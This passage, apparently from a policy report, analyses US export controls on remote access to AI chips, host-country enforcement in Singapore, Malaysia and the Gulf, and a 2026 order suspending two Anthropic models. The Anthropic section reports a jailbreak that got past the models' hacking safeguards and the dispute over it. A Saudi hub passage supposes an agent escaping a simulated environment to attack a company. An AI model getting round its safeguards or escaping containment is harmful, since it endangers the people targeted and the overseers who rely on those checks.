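The section also applies after delivery. BIS treats a new use of the chips as an in-country transfer, so an operator that starts providing covered companies with access above the threshold needs a licence, even if the chips do not move. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the operator or owner must get the authorisation, and sellers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement. An operator that bought its chips second-hand has the same duty as the original importer.

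A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building American chips into its own product. The EAR usually disregard a small proportion of American content in a foreign-made item under the *de minimis* rule, but exporters can't rely on that rule when they have knowledge that the item is for data centre use covered by section 744.24.

### Recommender systems and the 90-day provision

BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which are tools designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. An example is the software that chooses the next video in an app. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

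Suppose a company tests a recommender on shoppers simulated by a language model. Under this definition, the exception covers the recommender but probably not the chips running the language model, because that model generates text.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS published it in the Federal Register. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) incorrectly gave the effective date as 16 November, the day the rule was released. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to covered companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Some press reports wrongly applied this delay to the whole rule. Operators that take on such customers after 19 November get no grace period. Shipments already on their way could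 proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

WilmerHale pointed out that BIS did not identify which EAR prohibition an existing service would break under the 90-day provision, even though a licence normally permits something that a specific provision forbids. BIS also did not define "significant", although the term appears to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. An operator that ignores the deadline may therefore lose future supplies of chips, but it can't be sure whether it has also committed a violation.

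### When only the model runs on controlled chips

Section 744.24 doesn't seem to cover the ordinary servers that run a mock hospital network or a copied website unless they contain a listed chip. This is an inference from the section's list of covered categories, and the EAR's other end-use controls can still apply to such servers.

A Chinese developer can therefore keep its simulated environments in Shanghai, or use a foreign supplier's, without affecting the calculation, which counts only the accelerators running the model. If the developer rents more than 757 H100s in Malaysia, the operator there needs a licence whether the agent is learning to fill in hospital forms or to break into a corporate network. The environment may be the best evidence of what the developer is teaching the agent, but the operator's customer checks cover the company renting the chips and its owners.

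Suppliers of environments have no duties under the section as long as they provide only ordinary software and servers. Environments in which a neural network generates the simulated world are an exception. If that network runs on accelerators in the same data centre as the model, or a linked one, its chips and the model's count towards the same total.

The threshold also affects training more than testing. A covered company can use 94 servers with eight H100s each and stay below 12,000,000 TPP. Many models fit on one such server, so the company could run dozens of copies of an agent through a cyber range without anyone needing a licence. Training a large model from scratch usually takes thousands of chips.

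In the worked example, the Californian developer with American owners is not a covered company, and section 744.24 does not restrict its run unless it is training the agent for a D:5 client. In the variant where its parent is in Shanghai, the developer is covered, even though it is a Californian company with Californian staff. If it has been renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia since the summer, the operator has until 17 February to get a licence. The servers in Israel do not affect the analysis.

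The same Shanghai-owned developer could rent 1,000 H100s in Texas instead. Those chips stay in the United States, so there is no export or reexport, and an article in National Law Review concludes that the new section does not cover data centres there. American officials can demand an operator's records or search a building in Texas without asking another government, which may explain why a rule about Chinese access to compute leaves out domestic data centres.

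### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which someone sends the chips on to a forbidden user. The requirement depends only on the destination, so even a Malaysian university that wants chips for its own research needs a licence. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its officials cooperate on enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's National Security Advisor. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)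 also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports to BIS each month. The report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its own data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one.

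The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence if it rents out more than the threshold to Chinese customers from that data centre. The exemption also depends on who receives the hardware, which in the worked example is the Malaysian operator. The operator would presumably need a licence for its next shipment of chips even if it buys them entirely for its Californian customer.

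### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. IAPS and several law firms understood BIS's opinions to mean that the Act did not cover cloud services. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change the law, and WilmerHale inferred that the agency thought it needed new legislation.

The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act in two successive Congresses. The 2024 version stalled in the Senate. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back a separate Senate version, S. 3519, described in Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Neither had become law by 18 November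 2026, and both will lapse unless enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The two texts would give BIS different powers. IAPS compares them using the usual three types of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider also supplies the tools for building and training. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program over the internet. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, and only for users connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS recommended adding platform as a service, since a company can train a model on a managed platform without renting bare machines.

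The House text appears to cover all three. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would allow BIS to regulate foreign access over a network to any item subject to the EAR. This could matter more for simulations than section 744.24 does. A cyber range on an American supplier's servers is software, and the House text could let BIS require a licence before a foreign agent connects to it. IAPS warned that broad wording might give the executive sweeping authority over ordinary software services.

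BIS went ahead without either text by treating the service as a use of the chips. It calls section 744.24 a logical extension of the existing controls. This argument is strongest for new shipments, because BIS has long made exporters consider what a buyer will do with an item, and that includes renting it to a Chinese company. The argument is weaker for a chip that a Malaysian company bought lawfully in 2024 and has never moved. Requiring a licence there comes close to regulating the service itself, which BIS used to tell companies its rules did not cover. According to the Legal 500, BIS has materially narrowed its old position without abandoning it entirely.

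A court might have to decide between these views, but few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to sue it. Congress could also strengthen BIS's authority from then on by passing the bill, but opponents could cite the need for a new law as evidence that the 2026 rule had exceeded BIS's existing authority.

### Whether earlier rentals were already unlawful

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 provision. It now says that chips were "for" a covered company if that company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which it defines as using more than 50% of the total compute. On this reading, exporters who knowingly supplied such a data centre without a licence have been breaking the rules since 2023, and BIS told them they should disclose this voluntarily.

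The 50% test and the new threshold catch different arrangements:

- In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company renting 4,000 is below half. It has more than five times the new threshold, at about 63 million TPP.
- In a data centre with 200 H100s, a Chinese company renting 150 is the primary user. It has about a fifth of the new threshold.

BIS's reading of the INF Tech case would depend on how much of the Indonesian data centre's compute the company used and what the exporter knew when it shipped the servers. The reported number of chips does not establish either.

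Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and there are good reasons to doubt them. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 were public, and it hadn't withdrawn them. In May 2025 it described training for Chinese companies as a red flag for certain military uses, which would have been strange if it already considered such training illegal. The Diffusion Rule also moved the requirement for the fastest chips out of section 744.23 in January 2025, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS maintained in later guidance that the requirement had continued throughout.

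BIS can reply that its old opinions concerned the supplier of a service, whereas the 2023 provision concerned the seller of the chips. A company that shipped a data centre's worth of servers, knowing that one Chinese customer would use nearly all of them, had reason to ask whether the chips were for that customer. This argument is more persuasive for a customer using 95% of the compute than for one using 51%, since nobody outside BIS could have known before November 2026 that the threshold was half.

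### The arguments over the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a loophole that China had used for years. The argument for the rule is that refusing to sell a company chips because of what it could do with them is pointless if the company can rent the same chips. BIS said the dangers were faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and a shift in the military balance.

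Critics worry about the cost to American business. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* said that the Remote Access Security Act and another bill would probably hinder adversaries but also limit innovation in the United States. Industry groups and foreign governments have also objected to giving BIS such wide power over an international service, according to the Carnegie Endowment. BIS's exemption for American-owned data centres answers some of the commercial complaint, but it will strengthen the objections of foreign governments, whose own companies face the extra licence. Because the threshold is low, BIS will also receive applications about fairly small clusters, and its staff will have to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

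Another objection is that American policy is inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the government reviews applications to sell certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to buyers inside China. One condition is that a supplier's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume it ships to customers in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have.

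The government can defend having both policies, because each requires a licence and so leaves the decision with BIS. The January conditions also require the Chinese buyer to screen remote users. But if BIS approves large H200 sales to a Chinese company and refuses to let a Malaysian data centre rent 800 H200s to the same company, the refusal will do little for American security.

Enforcement is the hardest problem for supporters. The rule depends on honest answers from customers several steps removed from the American seller, and a shell company with no visible Chinese owner can rent chips until someone discovers the connection. American officials can't enter a data centre in Jakarta without Indonesia's consent, but they can refuse the operator more chips or put it on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The Vanguard USA's *BIS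 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also threatened measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

These threats are serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of accelerators, and less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. Singapore and Malaysia were already investigating shipments linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American agencies suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Where the host country doesn't cooperate, BIS may learn of a forbidden rental only after the training run has finished and the customer has copied the weights home.

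## How host countries respond in South-East Asia and the Gulf

BIS needs the cooperation of host countries to enforce the November rule abroad, but their own laws may allow the rentals that BIS restricts. Singapore and Malaysia say they don't enforce other countries' export controls, yet both act against companies that deceive suppliers or customs officers to evade those controls. In the Gulf, Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would let foreign law apply inside some data centres, and the United Arab Emirates has accepted American security terms in return for chips.

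### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, set out his government's position on 17 November 2026, the day after the United States announced its new rule. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to circumvent them or that break its own laws, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Evading a foreign rule that Singapore hasn't adopted is not in itself a Singaporean offence, so prosecutors must show that the company broke a domestic law.

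Singapore's authorities used fraud law in their first case. American rules lead a server maker to ask a buyer who will use the machines. A buyer in Singapore that deceives the supplier about this commits a crime there, whatever the reason for the question. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip-off, the authorities raided 22 locations and charged three men. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reported that two of them had allegedly promised in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised end users, and that the third had allegedly named a false end user in 2023. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Three men to be charged for fraud by false representation* (2025), the offence carries up to 20 years in prison, and customs officers were also looking for breaches of two trade laws.

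Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said the government didn't know whether they had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he told reporters, and he asked both Malaysia and the United States for information. He said the investigation was independent and that no foreign government had requested it.

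In July 2026 prosecutors brought more charges against four people and charged four companies for the first time. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) appears to concern the same servers as the 2025 case, since one of the people has the same surname as a man charged then.

The fraud law covers only buyers who lie. It would not have applied to a company that truthfully told its supplier it would install the servers in Johor and rent them to a Chinese customer. Under BIS's advice at the time, the supplier might well have shipped them.

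Many of the chips bought through Singapore also never enter the country. According to 2025 figures from HeadTopics, a site that compiles its reports partly by machine, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. The first figure measures revenue and the second measures chips, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap. Companies in Singapore place and pay for orders, and the supplier sends most of the goods straight to another country. Singaporean customs officers never see those chips, although the police can still question the company that signed the order. Wong said the government tracks how data centres in Singapore use the chips that do arrive, and offered to help American officials check them.

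### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) cites allegations that more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments reached Chinese firms through those subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The allegations against Megaspeed concern two kinds of conduct. If it sent advanced chips to China without a licence, it broke long-standing American rules. If the chips stayed in Johor and Chinese companies used them over a network, the legality before November 2026 depends on BIS's disputed new reading of its 2023 provision. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of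 the Chinese company Alibaba, which would be the second kind.

The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. It asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month American agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. The US Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

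Inspectors can tell whether chips are missing by counting the servers in a building, but they need customer contracts or usage logs to find out who has used the chips remotely. In the 1990s, security safeguard plans required supercomputer owners to keep such logs for American officials. An inspection in Singapore would also not show what was in a server rack in Malaysia.

Singapore has been running its own investigation of Megaspeed since February 2025. Officers are examining whether servers exported through Singapore and declared as bound for Malaysia ended up elsewhere. Police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over those declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. The investigation of the company and six other people continues.

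On 12 November 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had made repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 but had received only limited information about Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. It also complained of limited cooperation from the company. Super Micro replied that it had engaged with every Singaporean request and that Megaspeed had never been its customer (The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*). When reporters asked about the complaint, the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 case against a Super Micro co-founder and two other men, charged over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion of servers to China (The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

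American prosecutors may have had reasons to hold back evidence in an ongoing criminal case, but they have not given any publicly. Singapore's fraud cases depend on proving what a buyer told the supplier, which will be hard without the supplier's records.

At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in 2026 and found unused server racks without chips, Ang reports, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. Indonesia's powers under its own law to act on the missing chips are less clear. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that Indonesia has no dedicated export control regime, so an importer may be able to re-export goods without clear legal consequences. Thailand has a framework, she says, but hasn't fully implemented it.

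In late November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect because BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. This matters because most Nvidia processors are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* countered that another foreign direct product rule already covers the most advanced chips worldwide, and that BIS will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. McGuire's criticism still has some force for less powerful foreign-made chips.

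### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosures

Malaysia requires no permit to import advanced chips. Since July 2025, however, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transhipping high-performance American AI chips from or through the country has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The trade ministry says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Because it has its own permit requirement, Malaysia can use Malaysian law, rather than American law, to punish anyone who smuggles these chips out.

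The permit does not affect remote access, since a rented chip stays where it is. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysian rules do not require data centres to reveal their end users, and that people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 758 H100s that pass the American threshold need only about one megawatt. Some of the roughly 700 megawatts serving the Chinese market will power ordinary servers, but the rest could still support a very large number of rentals above the threshold.

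Nvidia had asked for more than the Malaysian government did, requiring its cloud partners to supply some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. That limit would have kept a single Chinese customer just under the 50% test that BIS announced in November 2026, but it won't keep an operator below the new threshold. A data centre with 1,547 H100s crosses the threshold if Chinese companies use 49% of them.

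Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, advised operators on 18 November to comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His advice does not make non-compliance an offence in Malaysia. He also said that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing rules and then inform all 117 approved data centre projects. On 10 November he had said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry said that it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether its chips had left the country.

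Johari has promised a law requiring data centre operators to report their electricity use and the number of chips they import that are under American export controls (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval. Existing operators must get American licences by 17 February 2027, so the law will probably arrive too late to help with that deadline. In November the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China.

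Speedmatrix installed its own servers in rented space, an arrangement called colocation. The owner of a colocation building supplies power, cooling and security, but may not know who is logging in to the tenant's machines.

On 24 November Malaysia went further in one respect. Tan reported that its investment authority would tell all operators about the seven blacklisted companies and advise against hosting them, leasing them space or providing them with services. The Entity List mainly restricts supplying those companies with items subject to the EAR, and leasing space is not normally an export. Malaysia's advice is therefore broader than the American restriction, but it is not binding.

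### Two operators in one building

The five-country licence requirement exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so two operators in the same Singapore building can face different rules. Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms group, needs a licence for Nvidia servers that an American cloud company there can receive without one, as long as the supplier reports to BIS each month.

Singtel's chip rental business mostly serves Singaporean public bodies and research agencies. It has installed 4 of its planned 6 megawatts, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, and expects the new rule to have a minimal effect. But it still has to fill the other 2 megawatts, and having no Chinese customers does not exempt it from the five-country licence requirement. Digital Realty, an American data centre company, said it might have an operating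 advantage.

BIS has a practical reason for the distinction. If an American cloud company lies about its customers, American officials can fine the parent or prosecute its managers at home, but they need Singapore's cooperation to act against a Singaporean company that lies. Still, the requirement is harder on honest local companies than this reasoning justifies, because BIS could have asked them for the same monthly reports and required licences only from those that refused.

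Singapore has responded by negotiating. Its ministries said they were exploring how to secure "trusted access" to chips for local companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*), and on 17 November the digital minister agreed with the head of BIS to work on practical arrangements.

### American leverage through operators

BIS's preference for American operators makes a review by Richardson and colleagues more important. The review covered 775 data centre projects and asked how often a foreign data centre is run by a company that answers to another government. In 2024 they used an AI-based search tool to look for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries, and found projects in 123. They recorded 26 variables for each project and checked the entries by hand. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it. The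 projects, some only planned, represented $360 billion of investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Chinese companies' projects outside China made up only 1% of total investment, though the researchers warn that public data on Chinese investment is poor. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

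The researchers then estimated how much of the world's compute the United States could claim jurisdiction over. They took a figure of 54% for compute located in the United States and added the American-operated share of the rest:

$$0.54 + (0.46 \times 0.48) \approx 0.76$$

With the AI share of 56%, the result is 80%. If American companies also ran every project whose operator is unknown, the first figure would be 93%. It may also be too high, because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run mostly by the biggest cloud companies, many of which are American. The search also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

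The researchers' starting list of American operators included Equinix, which has six data centres in Singapore. Equinix told The Business Times that as a colocation provider it does not directly provide access to compute. The United States can order Equinix to evict a tenant, but Equinix probably can't tell American officials which companies are using the tenant's chips or what they are training. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which own the servers and bill the customers, know much more.

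Richardson and colleagues suggest that jurisdiction over operators may be the second most far-reaching American tool for influencing AI development abroad, after controls on semiconductor technology. They expect Washington would have to negotiate its claims with the host countries. A host could make it illegal for an operator to hand over customer records, which would force the operator to break one country's law or the other's.

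The United States did not have this kind of leverage over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company whose subsidiary rented space from Malaysian landlords, so it had to work through Nvidia's sales and the host governments.

### China's objection

China's government objected the day after BIS announced the rule. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that the United States had "abused export controls" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, without naming any. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reported. (Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.)

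Beijing usually calls American rules about conduct abroad "long-arm jurisdiction". The objection has some weight here, since a contract between a Chinese customer and a Malaysian operator for work done in Malaysia has no American party. The United States answers that the chips are based on American technology and reached Malaysia under American conditions.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese companies to sue organisations that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Malaysian operator that cut off a Chinese customer in February to comply with US export controls could face such a suit in a Chinese court. The risk to the operator depends mainly on whether it has assets or business in China, because a Chinese court, like BIS, cannot seize servers in Johor.

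### Foreign law by invitation

Some governments let another state's law or security terms apply in a data centre they host. The model is an agreement that Estonia and Luxembourg signed in June 2017. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government registers in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the state can keep functioning if it loses its servers at home. The site is called a data embassy, but it has no diplomats and it was doubtful that the 1961 treaty protecting embassies would cover it, so the two governments wrote the protection into their own agreement. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's consent, and they may not search or seize the equipment or data. The premises remain Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg has given up its power to enforce the law there.

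Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend this idea to commercial computing. The kingdom's communications regulator published it in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. The draft has three classes of hub, and an enacted version may differ.

| Class of hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia | That government's |
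| Extended | A company that runs the data centre under an agreement with Saudi Arabia and with a foreign government's backing | That government's |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved service provider in Saudi Arabia | For the customers' content, that of a foreign state designated for the hub |

The private hub is similar to the Estonian arrangement. The virtual hub is the larger change, because an ordinary company could use one. If the German hospital group in the worked example put its records in a virtual hub designated for Germany, a German court could order the provider to hand them over, and Saudi authorities would be expected to help. This would not settle whether European data protection law allows the transfer.

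The draft mainly covers who controls stored data and is less suited to governing what an AI agent does. The American rules on the chips would still apply, since the chips would be in Saudi Arabia. If an agent broke out of a simulated environment in a hub and attacked a company elsewhere, investigators would want the logs quickly, but in a private hub with immunity like Estonia's, Saudi police could not collect them without the guest government's consent.

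In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than three times the Malaysian total. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies are to operate the data centres. The two governments said they would regulate access together and reserve the compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The Emirates also agreed to align its security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology.

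OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first part, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, and its builders planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025, during construction, the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both approvals depended on the companies meeting security and reporting requirements.

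Unlike Luxembourg, the Emirates has not promised to keep its officials out of the building. American influence comes from the operators' nationality and from the licences, which BIS can grant in stages as the campus grows. A Chinese-owned developer such as the one in the variant would probably fail the access rules before section 744.24 became relevant. If the two governments fell out after most of the chips had arrived, the United States could stop further shipments and order American companies to withdraw, but Emirati officials would still control the site and everything in it.

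## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same evening, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. Because an American company ran the models, the department could restrict them without the help from other governments that BIS needs to find out who is renting chips in Johor or Jakarta.

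### From the launch to the withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a restricted group. A person close to the company told Reuters that US officials had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

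Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then reported a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

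Lutnick required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, to any destination and to any foreign person. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it also cut off its American customers from both models. Its older models stayed available.

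On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable 5 remained.

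Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", including for future models, and to report malicious activity. As he described them, these commitments had no deadlines or tests that would let an outsider judge whether Anthropic was keeping them.

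### The dispute over the reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put more weight on the jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a trusted partner demonstrated a method that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. There was also a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

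Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic conceded that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, but argued that if a narrow one justified a recall, the same standard would stop new releases across the industry. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

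Both sides accept that someone got past a safeguard but disagree about how much harm this made possible. Outsiders can't settle that without seeing the demonstration. But the order was a poor fit for both possible dangers, criminal misuse and use by foreign military intelligence. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and if Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, a rule based on nationality would have left them connected. If the danger was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, Lutnick could have named those countries and spared the allies. The government's best reply is that a foreign intelligence service could open an account through a friendly country, and that officials believed they had only hours to act.

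Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. In February, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this suspicion. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Although OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an order, for a few days in late June both companies were supplying their strongest new model only to customers the government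 had approved.

### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a published rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. An order covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

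The letter had two legal bases:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

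Neither is an obvious basis for a worldwide ban. The first concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence use he suspected of a customer in a country such as Norway. The second is broader, but it authorises controls on exports, so the department had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

### Whether access to a model is an export

A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends it text and receives text back, while the weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling here, and the legal case is different for each.

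The weights are the easiest to regulate, because they are a file that someone can copy and send abroad. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, but mainly Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might need to repair the safeguards.

The model's answers are harder to classify. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Most of Fable 5's answers would not. Lutnick did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone make, and his order covered the models as a whole.

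The remaining possibility is that access itself is the export, which is how the order worked in practice. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services suggested otherwise, and Mayer Brown found them still on the agency's website. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government also had to show that letting someone query a model "releases" its technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a considerable stretch. BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

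The department could answer by pointing to distillation, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the replies. A rival might copy much of what the model can do this way without ever obtaining the weights. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary programs. The EAR's deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which computers execute, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make supplying object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make providing access to a model a release.

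The analogy is strong, but the government would have had good evidence of how serious distillation is. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation to extract capabilities from its models.

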